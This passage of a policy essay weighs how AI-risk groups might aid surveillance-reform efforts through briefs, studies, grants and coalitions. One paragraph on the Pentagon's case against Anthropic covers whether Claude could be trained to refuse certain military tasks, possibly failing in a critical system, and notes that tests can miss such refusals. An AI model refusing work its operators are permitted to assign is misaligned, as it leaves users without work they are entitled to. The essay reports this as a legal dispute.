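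The statute in California also covers only sabotage by "an adversary", while the one in Washington covers "any person" who manipulates a product. The D.C. Circuit decided that manipulation does not require a bad motive, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, objecting that a contractor must now accept the Pentagon's terms or risk being called a national security threat, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

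For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defense work, but those contractors may use it for other business. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, which was still open in November. Neither court decided whether the Pentagon may use AI to analyze purchased data about Americans, because Anthropic had not sued over that.

The judges also disagreed about whether Anthropic could enforce its limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude. Lin found that the limits were purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. Katsas wrote that the company was "willing and able" to enforce them through training, and that Claude might therefore fail in a critical system. Both may be partly right, since a company that can't access a model after delivery could still train the next version to refuse certain tasks.

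Some frontier-risk groups know enough to have explained how reliably training produces refusals, whether refusals spread to tasks nobody meant to block, and how a customer could test for them before relying on a model. They could have done so in a brief supporting neither party. The brief might not have changed much, because courts usually judge an agency's decision on the information the agency had at the time. It might even have helped the Pentagon, since to be honest the groups would have had to admit that such tests can miss refusals.

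### Whether briefs influence judges

At the main stage in the D.C. Circuit, 15 briefs supported Anthropic and one, by Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, supported the government. Thayer argued that a supplier who can withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage, according to the institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. The majority reached a similar conclusion. Thayer's brief may have had no influence, because the government's own lawyers were also defending the designation, but the 15 briefs for Anthropic clearly did not decide the case.

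In *The Influence of Amicus Curiae Briefs on the Supreme Court* (2000), Joseph Kearney and Thomas Merrill examined more than 6,000 Supreme Court cases from 1946 to 1995. A side with one or two supporting briefs tended to win more often if its opponent had none, but larger advantages brought little or no further benefit.

Janet Box-Steffensmeier, Dino Christenson and Matthew Hitt asked whether the standing of the groups matters as well as their number. For *Quality Over Quantity* (2013), they mapped which groups had signed briefs together in Supreme Court cases from 1946 to 2001. They treated well-connected groups in this network as more powerful, and compared the power of each side's groups with how the justices voted. The side with the more powerful groups did better when both sides had about the same number of briefs, but the groups' power made very little difference when one side had many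 more.

A frontier-risk group with few past briefs would score low on this measure. It could expect to add more by joining an ACLU brief than by filing alone, but only when the two sides have similar support. With 15 briefs on one side and one on the other, even the ACLU's standing would probably have made little difference.

Paul Collins, Pamela Corley and Jesse Hamner (2015) studied how briefs influence the text of decisions instead of the result. In *The Influence of Amicus Curiae Briefs on U.S. Supreme Court Opinion Content*, they used plagiarism-detection software to find passages that the justices had taken from briefs. How much the justices borrowed depended largely on the quality of a brief's argument and on who filed it. This is more encouraging for a newcomer, who can at least control the quality.

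All three studies cover the Supreme Court, where the justices choose their cases and have more time than a trial judge facing an emergency motion. Groups may also tend to support the side that already has the better case, which would make their briefs look more effective than they are. The studies give some reason to expect that a good brief sometimes helps, mostly when the judges would otherwise have heard little on the point.

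### What a frontier-risk group could measure

Judges and legislators have often heard that AI makes surveillance cheap, but rarely how cheap. Guariglia gave the subcommittee a figure for the share of software flaws that safer programming languages would prevent, but none for what AI adds to surveillance. The ACLU's brief also lacks such a figure. Only about four of its roughly 30 pages cover what AI tools add, and those pages mostly cite news stories and government documents. A frontier-risk group could have given the ACLU better evidence for them.

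The Swiss experiment described earlier is an example of a useful measurement. Its agents named 19 of the 43 people, one of them wrongly. At the same rates, agents working through 100,000 phones would name about 44,000 people, about 2,300 of them wrongly. The estimate of 2,300 could easily be several times too high or too low, because a single error in a small sample is weak evidence. A committee would still want to know the estimate, because each mistake could put the wrong person under investigation.

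A larger American test would settle much of this. A group could recruit 500 volunteers who agree to share their real location histories, mix their records with other data as a broker would, and ask several models to identify them. The group should report the cost of each correct name, the share of names that were wrong, and how both change when the models also have browsing records or social media posts. It could then repeat the test with each new generation of models.

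At the Swiss price, running one model on 500 people would cost about $1,100. Two staff working for three months would cost about $88,000, and paying each volunteer $50 would add $25,000, for a total of perhaps $115,000. That is far more than a letter costs, but about a seventh of the estimated yearly cost of a surveillance campaign. The group would have to protect the volunteers' data and should probably publish the success rates but not the working software, because stalkers could use it.

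Such a study might also improve a bill. If it showed that agents can pick out most Americans' records in a mixed dataset for a few dollars each, the SAFE Act's sponsors would have good reason to rewrite their compromise on data brokers.

### Whether expertise stays closer to the mission

Supplying expertise should cause less mission drift than signing a letter, since the group talks about AI and leaves surveillance law to others. A group that submits a measurement takes a position only on what models can do, whereas signing the four-part June letter meant taking a position on the surveillance court's outside lawyers. A group that supplies expertise also chooses its own words, which few signers of a coalition letter can do.

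The claim is weaker if mission drift includes staff time, because signing takes about three hours and the study described above takes about a thousand. If the group would not otherwise have tested how well models identify people, it has moved a large part of its research budget to surveillance. But if it already tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, the study is one more test, and the results are also relevant to stalking, blackmail and targeted fraud.

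Joining FIRE's brief would have required a frontier-risk group to support the argument that a model's output is its maker's protected speech. An AI company could use the same argument against a law that requires it to change how a dangerous model behaves. For a group that wants such laws, joining the brief would have been a worse departure from its mission than anything in the June letter, even though agreeing to it would have taken only a few hours.

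A declaration or a statement for the record avoids that problem, because the expert can limit it to one technical question. The group should still run the test before anyone asks for it, because court deadlines can be short. The California judge gave outside groups four days, which is enough time to add a finished result to a brief but not to recruit 500 volunteers.

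## Grants to rights organizations

A funder can support a campaign against surveillance without learning surveillance law by paying people who already know it. Most frontier-risk groups can't do this because they raise money rather than give it away. Encode and ARI have both relied on grants, and if either passed some of its money to EFF without telling its donors, they could reasonably object. The Future of Life Institute is unusual because it both campaigns and makes grants.

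A few large donors therefore make the decision for most of the field. One is Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, who gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list* (Estonian World, 2026) reports that he has given about $150 million to more than 300 projects through the fund, and describes him as a founder and funder of the Future of Life Institute. He also led an early investment round in Anthropic, and *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* (Shapira, 2026) calls him one of the company's largest shareholders. This could become awkward for anyone who takes his money and then defends Anthropic.

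More donors may soon be in the same position. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Mowshowitz (2026) expects a lot of new charitable money from people who can sell shares when Anthropic and OpenAI go public.

### Kinds of grant

General support is money that the recipient may spend on any of its charitable work. The giver chooses the organization and later decides whether to renew, but otherwise has no say. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announces $50 million of unrestricted grants to 163 nonprofits, an average of about $307,000 each. The recipients work on community services, the arts and local journalism rather than surveillance, but the grants show how few conditions a giver can set. The foundation paid for work with AI but let the nonprofits choose any AI tool or none.

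A project grant pays for specific work, such as a lawsuit over data purchases or the 500-person identification test described above. It gives the funder less control than it seems to. If EPIC already planned to spend $100,000 on its data broker work, a $100,000 grant for that work lets it spend the money it had set aside on something else.

Under US tax law, a private foundation may not earmark a grant for lobbying, but it may give general support to a charity that lobbies, or pay for the part of a project that isn't lobbying. General support is therefore usually the safer way to help a coalition that is trying to change a bill, while a project grant works well for a lawsuit or a study.

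In a pooled fund, several donors combine their money and a committee decides who gets it. The Responsible Technology Youth Power Fund (2026) gave $1.9 million to 24 organizations in April, in one-year grants of $50,000 to $100,000. It has ten co-funders, including Omidyar Network, and its steering committee includes young leaders from earlier grantees. A donor with no contacts among rights organizations could learn a lot from such a committee. But this fund works on AI, mental health and climate, so a donor who cared mainly about surveillance would have to persuade the other co-funders to fund work on it.

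A matching pledge is a promise to add to what other donors give, up to a limit. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, applicants could choose a rate between 25 cents and $4 for each outside dollar. The Centre for the Governance of AI chose 25 cents on a pledge of $696,000, so it had to raise almost $2.8 million to collect the full amount. EFF has many individual members and could probably meet a match easily, but the funder wouldn't know whether those members would have given anyway.

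Regranting means giving money to someone else who picks the recipients. Lightcone Commons, a platform that made its first grants in 2026, lets funders read evaluators' assessments before committing money, then follow one or more evaluators or choose recipients themselves. If two funders want to support the same project, they share its cost in proportion to what each is giving in the round. For a $50,000 project, a funder giving $900,000 would pay $45,000 and one giving $100,000 would pay $5,000. Funders also pay a 5 percent fee, of which 2 percentage points go to the evaluators.

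Anyone giving at least $100,000 in the year can join and bring an evaluator. Evaluators may recommend any organization, even one that hasn't applied. A donor who worries about AI surveillance but doesn't know the field could bring a privacy lawyer, who could recommend EPIC.

| Type of grant | What the giver decides | Who decides the rest |
|---|---|---|
| General support | Which organization gets the money, and whether to renew | The recipient |
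| Project grant | Which work the money is for | The recipient, within the project |
| Pooled fund | Whether to join | The fund's committee |
| Matching pledge | The most it will pay | Other donors, whose gifts release the money |
| Regranting | Whose judgment to trust | The evaluator |

### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round

Twelve evaluators, called recommenders, judged the fund's applications in 2025. For each application, a recommender drew a curve showing how valuable another dollar would be at each level of funding. These curves usually slope downward, because the first $100,000 might pay for a lawyer the applicant badly needs and the fourth $100,000 for a slightly better office. Tallinn also drew curves, which showed how much he valued letting each recommender allocate another dollar.

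Software then turned the curves into grants. According to Mowshowitz, participants in this method, which Lightcone Commons also uses, take turns giving money to whichever opportunity has the highest remaining value on their own curves. The software also simulated an extra recommender whose curves were the average of everyone else's. The recommenders discussed the applications and revised their curves during the round, and Tallinn could adjust the final amounts.

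The method favors applications that at least one recommender is excited about over those that all of them mildly like. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), for example, reports a recommendation of $516,000 for Encode, of which $504,000 came from the three recommenders on one specialized track. The six on the main track recommended only $12,000, and Encode received nothing under the simulated average. A rights organization that applied would need one enthusiastic recommender rather than the support of a majority.

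The recommendations came to $34.33 million, far above the $10 million to $20 million the fund had planned. About $9.7 million of this was matching pledges, which recipients could collect only by raising money elsewhere.

Two specialized tracks, Freedom and Fairness, ran alongside the main one. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2025) defines a free society as one where people can pursue their goals without fearing arbitrary interference from those in power, and warns that AI makes it much easier to control others. It says freedom and fairness only happen to look right-wing or left-wing in current politics. Shapira, a recommender in the 2026 round, includes privacy among the liberties the Freedom Track is meant to protect. A campaign against warrantless surveillance would fit that description well.

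The Freedom Track's three recommenders directed $13.99 million, although the fund had expected $2 million to $4 million. Not all of this money went to civil liberties, because recommenders on every track could support any application. The three put $1.56 million into the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on extinction risk from AI, and $1 million into a research program on intelligent behavior in biological and social systems.

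The applications give a better idea of what the money was for. Those aimed only at freedom received $1.11 million, or 3 percent of the total. Another $10.71 million went to applications aimed at both freedom and fairness, and $18.91 million, more than half of the total, went to applications aimed at neither. Even the $1.11 million is probably an overestimate of support for privacy, since free speech and self-government also count as freedom.

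The published list of nearly 90 entries does not include the ACLU, EFF, EPIC, the Brennan Center, Demand Progress or the Center for Democracy and Technology. The list covers "most" of the final recommendations, so it could omit one of them, but that seems unlikely for such well-known groups. They may simply not have applied. The fund is known for its work on extinction risk, and a privacy lawyer may not have heard of it. Its staff could fix this fairly easily, because the fund has had a committee since 2024 that makes grants without waiting for applications, according to Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*.

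The 2026 round will be a better test of the fund's interest in surveillance. Applications closed on April 22, about five weeks after the coalition's letter on data brokers and two months after Anthropic's chief executive refused the Pentagon's terms, so applicants and recommenders had time to react to these events. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) planned to give $20 million to $40 million, again with $2 million to $4 million for the Freedom Track. It expected to announce the main results in September but had apparently not published them by early December.

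### Grantees that later took up surveillance

Three recipients of the 2025 money took public positions in 2026 on surveillance or on the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Encode signed the March 19 letter on data brokers. The Foundation for American Innovation, which was recommended for $777,000, published the March 5 letter to the armed services committees and filed a brief in Anthropic's case. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which was recommended for $150,000 (a third of it as a matching pledge), wrote the post on OpenAI's contract that Senator Warren later cited.

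The three recommendations total $1.44 million, more than the fund gave to all the applications aimed only at freedom. All three were for general support. Funders may therefore have done more to fight surveillance by keeping capable policy organizations running than by paying for work on civil liberties.

The grants may not have caused any of this. The fund announced them before the dispute began, and Encode had opposed facial recognition years earlier. The Future of Life Institute and The Alliance for Secure AI signed the same March letter, though neither is on the fund's list. Most of the other recipients do technical research or work on subjects with little connection to surveillance, and they did not become privacy advocates after receiving grants. At most, general support meant that these three groups had staff with time to respond when the dispute came.

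Because Tallinn holds a stake in Anthropic, a critic could say that one of the company's shareholders funded the Foundation for American Innovation, which then took the company's side in court. The evidence that the grant bought this support is weak, because the grant came first and the foundation's brief asked the judges to preserve the Pentagon's lawful powers. But the accusation is easy to make and takes longer to answer. Courts require disclosure of who paid for a brief, but this would not normally cover a general grant from the year before. A rights organization that accepts money from Tallinn, or from a donor who got rich at Anthropic, should mention it whenever it defends the company, even if no rule requires it.

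### What other funders give, and what a grant could buy

Other grants from AI-risk donors for work on surveillance are hard to find. The closest fit is the Future of Life Institute's program on power concentration, worth up to $5 million. Coefficient Giving's support for ARI is also indirectly related, because ARI later announced the June 18 letter. Omidyar Network's contribution to the youth fund supports work on technology and accountability in general.

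The size of a useful grant depends on who receives it. The ACLU and its affiliated foundation spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year, EFF spends tens of millions at most, and EPIC spends a few million. A grant as large as Encode's would be a tiny share of the ACLU's budget but might be a tenth of EPIC's. At the salaries assumed earlier, $350,000 would pay for one more lawyer for two years, from one renewal of Section 702 to the next.

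The legal scholar David Pozen has suggested that changes in tax law since 1969 push foundations toward litigation by giving it clearer tax benefits than other strategies. Witt (2025), in *Ten Arguments in The Radical Fund (Part 2)*, doubts that this has much effect. He compares a movement to a cook making pie crust. If flour gets cheaper, the cook makes more crust but keeps the same ratio of flour to butter, because the recipe needs both. Likewise, tax incentives change a movement's mix of strategies only if the movement thinks one strategy can replace another.

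The fight over surveillance supports Witt's view. The Supreme Court's rulings on location tracking didn't stop agencies from buying data, so reformers still need Congress to pass legislation. A donor who pays only for litigation can still help lobbying indirectly if the organization has other money it can move there.

A grant achieves more at a small organization, but it also gives the donor more power over that organization. The problem is old, and the best-known example involves a fund run by the ACLU's founder.

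### The NAACP and the Garland Fund

Charles Garland inherited a million dollars and thought it wrong to keep the money. Roger Baldwin, who led the ACLU, persuaded him to put it into the American Fund for Public Service, usually called the Garland Fund. The fund began work in 1922. Garland told the directors not to use promises or conditions to control the groups they supported. One of the first grants was $2,500 to help the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) publicize a federal bill against lynching.

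Francis argues in *The Price of Civil Rights* (2019) that the fund later redirected the NAACP's focus from racial violence to segregated schools. She counted mentions of racial violence, labor, education and voting in the minutes of the NAACP's board meetings from 1911 to 1940. Racial violence was mentioned most in every year up to 1931, after which education became much more prominent.

In May 1929, the fund's directors stopped accepting applications and decided to consider only projects that board members or their committees proposed. That autumn, a committee suggested a legal campaign for Black civil rights costing about $300,000. The smallest item in its budget was $10,000 for work on lynching. James Weldon Johnson, a leader of the NAACP and the only Black member of the fund's board, had put lynching first in a list of recommendations five years earlier.

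The board wanted something cheaper, so its treasurer, Morris Ernst, pressed Walter White of the NAACP for a smaller plan. White delayed, asked Ernst exactly what he wanted, and finally sent a draft that followed Ernst's suggestions, adding that he had "no pride of authorship". In 1930 the directors voted six to five to approve $100,000 for lawsuits over schools, railroad cars, juries and housing. The plan no longer covered racial violence. A joint committee of three members from the fund and two from the NAACP supervised the money.

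Then the Depression reduced the value of the fund's investments, and the board cut the first payment to $10,000, with perhaps another $10,000 later. Charles Hamilton Houston, the NAACP's new lawyer, decided that this was enough for only one issue and chose education. The campaign eventually led to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 decision against segregated schools. Francis thinks the decision would never have happened without the fund's money.

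Francis uses the term "movement capture" for private funders using money to change what a movement works on. She expects it mostly when an organization is young or short of money and has few other donors. This describes the NAACP of the 1920s, which had never received a gift of $1,000 or more before the Garland Fund supported it.

The historian John Fabian Witt has answered her in two different ways. Legal History Blog (2020) summarizes an exchange between them in which he argued that the NAACP's leaders had quietly redirected the fund's money to an agenda they already had. By 2025 he found the question of who had captured whom less interesting. He now writes of "mutual remaking", in which Black organizations learned about organizing from the unions that the fund supported, and those unions learned how much white workers' racism held the unions back.

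He also shows that the fund's board members had no shared agenda to impose. Communists on the board, with Baldwin's help, opposed the NAACP grant because they wanted the money to go to groups closer to the party. The board approved the grant by a single vote.

Francis is more convincing than Witt about the 1930 plan. White's letters are good evidence that Ernst set the plan's terms, and Witt's account of mutual learning doesn't explain what became of the campaign against lynching. Her case is weaker on the final choice of education, which the NAACP's own lawyer made after the money had run short. Johnson had also recommended work on school funding in 1924, though only as the last of five ideas. A board will spend more time discussing whatever it has a grant for, so the change in the minutes doesn't prove that the board's members cared less about lynching.

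The sociologists J. Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert studied foundation grants to the later civil rights movement in *Channeling Black Insurgency* (1986). They argued that foundations mostly reacted to protest that others had started, and that their money favored professional organizations over local ones. On this view, funders can change a movement by choosing whom to support, without rewriting anyone's plan.

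### How a frontier-risk funder could redirect a campaign

A grant can draw a rights organization away from its other work even if neither it nor the funder does anything wrong. Suppose a frontier-risk funder offered EPIC $500,000 to study how AI identifies people in purchased data. EPIC would have good reason to accept. It might hire two specialists, lead its next few letters with AI, and give less attention to the warrant rule or to the companies that must assist with surveillance. Two years later the funder might move on, leaving EPIC unable to pay the specialists and its coalition without some of the other work it had relied on EPIC to do.

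Funders can also apply pressure through small requests. An organizer writing in The Forge describes a press conference that seemed harmless but distracted a coalition from ideas its members thought would work better. The organizer calls the experience a crash course in how funders relate to strategy.

The Garland Fund at first accepted only proposals that came from the recipients. This is a partial safeguard, because applicants who need money will still write what they think the funder wants, as White's draft shows. A funder should ask to see the organization's existing plan for the next two years and fund part of it. It can also keep its grant to a modest share of the organization's budget and give a year's notice before it stops. General support makes all of this easier, because the organization doesn't have to invent a project to get the money.

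Experts who help choose grants may favor groups they have ties to. Witt notes that the Garland Fund had almost no paid staff and relied on its directors' knowledge, and that the directors knew most about groups they belonged to. More and more of the money went to insiders' projects, including the NAACP campaign. The youth fund has a similar problem. The leader of AI Consensus, an earlier grantee, joined its steering committee, and AI Consensus is also among this year's 24 recipients. A privacy lawyer qualified to evaluate surveillance grants will probably have worked for one of the applicants. The funder should still consult that lawyer, but also someone from a competing organization.

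### Legal and political risks to the funder

In September 2025 President Trump signed the memorandum *Countering Domestic Terrorism and Organized Political Violence*. It directs federal investigators to look at people and institutions that fund political violence, as well as those who commit it. Under the memorandum, the Treasury must trace the money and the Internal Revenue Service must ensure that no tax-exempt organization finances such violence, even indirectly. The memorandum associates violence with motives such as "anti-Americanism" and hostility toward traditional views on family and religion, which many peaceful organizations could be accused of.

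A lawsuit about data brokers is not political violence, and a memorandum can't make lawful advocacy a crime. A funder is much more likely to face an investigation that finds nothing but takes two years and requires many lawyers. The investigators might ask for emails with every grantee, and the funder's bank might become concerned. The Garland Fund fought the tax authorities for years over its exemption, even though it spent less than 5 percent of its assets on administration.

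The current government is also unlikely to assume that funders are acting in good faith. HistPhil's *Radical Fund Book Forum* (2026) describes the people running it as "openly hostile" to mainstream philanthropy and adds that research-based appeals have had little effect on policymakers. The second point is discouraging for a donor who wants to fund a study of what AI can do with location data. It applies less to Congress, where Republicans such as Mike Lee and Andy Biggs already want limits on data purchases and might use the results.

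The risk depends a good deal on the recipient. The ACLU sues the administration over many issues besides surveillance, including immigration and protest. General support helps pay for all of those lawsuits, so a hostile official could connect the funder to any of them. A project grant to EPIC for work on data purchases would be much easier to explain, because the agreement would state what the money was for. But the grant would be somewhat less useful, because the funder could not earmark it for lobbying, and EPIC might need a lobbyist more than another study.

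## Alliances limited to one issue

A frontier-risk group with no money to give can still agree to work with rights organizations on one question for a year or two. Groups that often sign the same letters become allies in this sense only when they meet regularly, see each other's drafts early enough to change them, divide up the work, and expect help the next time without having to make the case for it again.

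Most alliances of this kind are informal. *About Coalition Lobbying*, from SMACNA, a trade association of sheet metal contractors, explains that a lobbying coalition typically has no staff or budget of its own. One member calls the meetings, and the others contribute their own people.

### Who joins and who does the work

Coalition members contribute very different amounts. Kevin Hula's *Lobbying Together* (1999), based on 130 interviews with lobbyists and interest group leaders in transportation, education and civil rights, describes three types of members. Core members run the coalition and care about the whole result. Specialists care about one provision or bring one skill. Peripheral members, whom Hula calls "tag alongs", mostly lend their names and get information in return.

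A frontier-risk group would fit best as a specialist on AI and purchased data, leaving the surveillance court to the Brennan Center.

Heaney and Leifeld (2017), in *Contributions by Interest Groups to Lobbying Coalitions*, studied 171 prominent groups and 74 coalitions in US health policy, and asked a representative of each coalition which members led it. The average coalition included about 14 of these groups, and fewer than four of them were leaders. Founders held only 102 of the 271 leading roles, so a group that joins late can easily end up leading. This helps a newcomer that wants to lead, but a group that planned to spend only an hour a month could end up with more work than it intended.

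Members also did more in coalitions that mixed groups close to Democrats with groups close to Republicans, perhaps because they thought such coalitions were more likely to succeed. This is mildly encouraging for surveillance reform, which has supporters in both parties. But the interviews date from 2003 and 2004, when Congress was less polarized, and a coalition that already looks promising may attract both more effort and a wider mix of groups.

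*Interest groups' decisions to join alliances or work alone* (Hojnacki, 1997) found that the costs of joining an alliance probably outweigh the benefits when a group has a narrow interest in the issue and its potential allies have little to contribute. Joining looks better when groups that seem essential to success already belong, when the opposition is strong and organized, or when a group exists mainly to express a cause.

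A frontier-risk group's narrow interest in Section 702 counts against joining a coalition. But the group is a cause group, it would face formidable opponents in the intelligence agencies, and its allies would include the ACLU, all of which count in favor. On balance, Hojnacki's findings favor joining, as long as the group can keep its distinct identity, which organizations worry about losing in coalitions.

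An alliance also has to last long enough to be useful. Levi and Murphy (2006), in *Coalitions of Contention*, compared successful and failed attempts to build coalitions for the 1999 protests against the World Trade Organization in Seattle. They call a coalition that forms around a single protest an "event coalition". Even event coalitions needed more than common interests and a common way of describing the problem. The organizations also had to expect to gain from pooling their resources, make believable promises to contribute their share, and be able to settle disputes.

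Members of an event coalition have to keep those promises for only a few weeks or months, while a lasting coalition has to survive staff departures, budget cuts and elections that change what its members want. A single renewal of Section 702 resembles an event, even if Congress keeps postponing it, so a group new to surveillance policy can sensibly commit to working on one renewal before promising anything longer.

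### Left and right on surveillance, 2013 to 2024

Cooperation between left and right on surveillance looks like a series of event coalitions whose members repeatedly encountered one another. It began in earnest in June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency contractor, revealed that the agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk.

In July 2013 two congressmen from Michigan tried to stop the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. Justin Amash, a libertarian Republican, wanted to repeal Barack Obama's health care law, while John Conyers, a Democrat, wanted the government to insure everyone. Their amendment did not involve health care, and it lost by only 205 to 217. 94 Republicans and 111 Democrats voted for it. In October more than 100 organizations and companies, including the ACLU and the conservative group FreedomWorks, backed a rally in Washington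 under the name Stop Watching Us.

Congress banned the bulk collection in the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015, which passed the House 338 to 88 and the Senate 67 to 32. Conyers supported the act, but Amash voted against it because he thought it was too weak. EFF withdrew its support shortly before the vote, after an appeals court ruled the phone program illegal and EFF decided that Congress could now do better. Limiting the alliance to surveillance kept health care out of it but couldn't stop the partners from disagreeing about how much reform to accept.

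In May 2020 Mike Lee and Patrick Leahy, a Vermont Democrat, won the Senate vote on their amendment on outside lawyers for the surveillance court. On the same day Ron Wyden and Steve Daines, a Montana Republican, got 59 votes for requiring a warrant to obtain browsing and search records, one short of the 60 they needed. The bill they were all trying to amend never became law, so the Lee-Leahy amendment did not take effect.

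The alliance came closest to achieving its present aims in April 2024, when the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act over the Biden administration's objections. Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, had sponsored the bill in the House, and the Judiciary Committee had approved it without a vote against. In the full House, 123 Republicans and 96 Democrats voted for it, and neither group was large enough to pass it alone.

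The partners kept their other disagreements out of the alliance mainly by working on short texts about one government power and letting each side explain its support its own way. They also chose examples that would worry both sides. In the coalition letter that EPIC joined in June 2026, the signers mention improper searches for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, for members of Congress, and for protesters "on both the left and right".

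The partners don't always have to appear together, either. On April 10, 2026, Americans for Prosperity sent Congress its own letter (*Letter of Support*, 2026). The group asked for a warrant rule and an end to the data broker loophole, as the mostly progressive coalition did, but it didn't have to sign alongside Indivisible.

Single-issue alliances have two weaknesses. First, they depend on congressional leaders to allow a vote. According to the letter that EPIC joined, leaders had always allowed votes on meaningful reforms when FISA came up for renewal, until they refused in 2026. Second, a narrow aim can leave the government another way to do the same thing. The signers argue that agencies now buy the kind of bulk data that Congress tried in 2015 to stop them from collecting. An alliance against the government obtaining bulk data on Americans without a court order would have covered both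 collection and purchase, but it would have been harder to assemble than one against a single phone program.

### The Future of Life Institute and Stop Killer Robots

The Future of Life Institute's work on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, shows that a frontier-risk group can cooperate with human rights organizations for more than ten years. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, now usually called Stop Killer Robots, started in April 2013. Its leading members have included Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch.

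The institute first contributed the names of AI researchers. Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, reports that more than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 other people had signed a letter, which the institute helped organize, calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". Peter Asaro, writing for the campaign in Scientific American's *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction*, welcomed the letter but added that governments still had to act. The campaign then had 54 member organizations and plenty of lawyers and disarmament experts, so well-known researchers were a useful addition.

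The institute also brought publicity. It estimated that 70 million people had watched its 2017 film *Slaughterbots*, about small drones that hunt people, by the end of 2018. The Future of Life Institute's *2018 Annual Report* (2019) describes a pledge by more than 240 companies and organizations not to help develop or use lethal autonomous weapons. The campaign then invited the institute to present at a side event during UN talks in Geneva.

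A smaller effort in 2018 had the clearest result. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, organized a boycott of a South Korean university that planned to open an AI weapons lab with an arms company. The institute helped, and more than 50 researchers from 30 countries joined. Within a week the university promised not to develop autonomous weapons that lacked meaningful human control.

The institute was what Hula calls a specialist, and none of this required it to help run the campaign. It is not on the campaign's 2018 or 2024 lists of steering committee members, and most of the $3 million it spent in 2018 went to AI safety research.

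#### How narrow the aim stayed

In 2018 Stop Killer Robots wanted to ban fully autonomous weapons before anyone used them. By 2021 it wanted a treaty that would prohibit some weapons and regulate others, so its proposed remedy had changed more than its subject. Its *Annual Report 2024* (2025) still describes 274 member organizations with "1 shared goal". But the vision in the same report also covers policing and border control, and includes challenging the "inequalities and oppressions" that technology reproduces.

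Stop Killer Robots then deliberately widened its work. Its executive director, Nicole van Rooijen, writes in the *Annual Report 2025* that the campaign now also covers AI systems that suggest targets or support military decisions. She describes a "pipeline of harm" that starts when someone collects personal data without consent and can end with a weapon aimed at a person. The treaty remains the main objective, and van Rooijen says the campaign doesn't want to be the expert on every stage.

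An alliance with one official goal can still change a good deal in ten years. The campaign had a good reason to widen its work, because an army can cause much of the same harm with software that picks targets for a human to approve. The change probably suits the Future of Life Institute, which already opposes AI surveillance. It might not suit a member that joined only to keep machines from deciding to kill, since the campaign now begins with data collection.

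#### What it achieved by November 2026

The campaign has not won its treaty, but it helped move the subject from meetings of specialists to votes by most of the world's governments. In 2023, 164 states supported the first UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023). Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that 76 states wanted to start negotiations by September 2026. Seventy of them were voting members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which the talks take place, and made up a majority of its members.

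Before the convention's review conference in November, Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots jointly asked governments for a one-year mandate to negotiate binding rules (Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). On November 21, the governments instead agreed to spend two years developing an "instrument". A group of experts will recommend whether it should be binding (Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026).

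The convention works by consensus, so one country can block what all the others want. *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that activists blamed Russia and the United States in particular. Stop Killer Robots called the result "watered-down". Max Tegmark, commenting separately for the institute, complained that governments were content to talk about the issue "for the 14th year".

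It is hard to tell how much of the progress the campaign caused, and harder to tell how much the institute contributed. The Red Cross and governments such as Austria's also pushed for a treaty, and the use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine made the subject more urgent. The institute's best-known contributions came years before the 2026 talks. The boycott is much better evidence of the institute's influence, because the university changed its position within days.

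The surveillance coalition needs a majority in Congress and leaders who will allow a vote, and it may get both in 2027. In that respect, its task is easier than that of an alliance facing a government with a veto, because no alliance is large enough to outvote it.

### Rules that keep an alliance limited

Stop Killer Robots has published enough of its rules to serve as a model. Its *Membership Procedures* (2021) let a nonprofit join with a short application and no fee, and its *Terms of Reference* (2018) explain how the steering committee works. The table compares these rules with ones that an alliance on data purchases could adopt.

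| Rule | Stop Killer Robots | An alliance on data purchases |
|---|---|---|
| One stated aim | A treaty that prohibits and regulates autonomous weapons | A law against buying data that would otherwise require a court order |
| No duty to support other demands | Members commit only to the treaty, but can lose membership for violating the campaign's values | Members may ignore or oppose each other's positions on anything else |
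| Separate public voices | The steering committee approves texts in the campaign's name | Nobody uses a member's name without its written consent |
| An end date | None | The end of the next Section 702 renewal, unless members choose to rejoin |
| A way to leave | An email, at any time | The same, and the convener removes the name within two days |

The campaign's steering committee can expel a member "in its sole discretion", on grounds that include changing position on the weapons, harming the campaign's reputation and violating its values. A human rights coalition has good reason to protect its name, but a frontier-risk group that works with Republicans on AI testing might wonder whether that work could count as harming the campaign's reputation. In a surveillance alliance, the group should ask for a clause stating that cooperation with either party on other subjects is not a reason for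 removal.

A group that finds these duties too demanding may be able to endorse the aim without becoming a member. Stop Killer Robots encourages think tanks, companies and politicians to do this by adding their names to the call for a treaty. Endorsers have no part in running the campaign.

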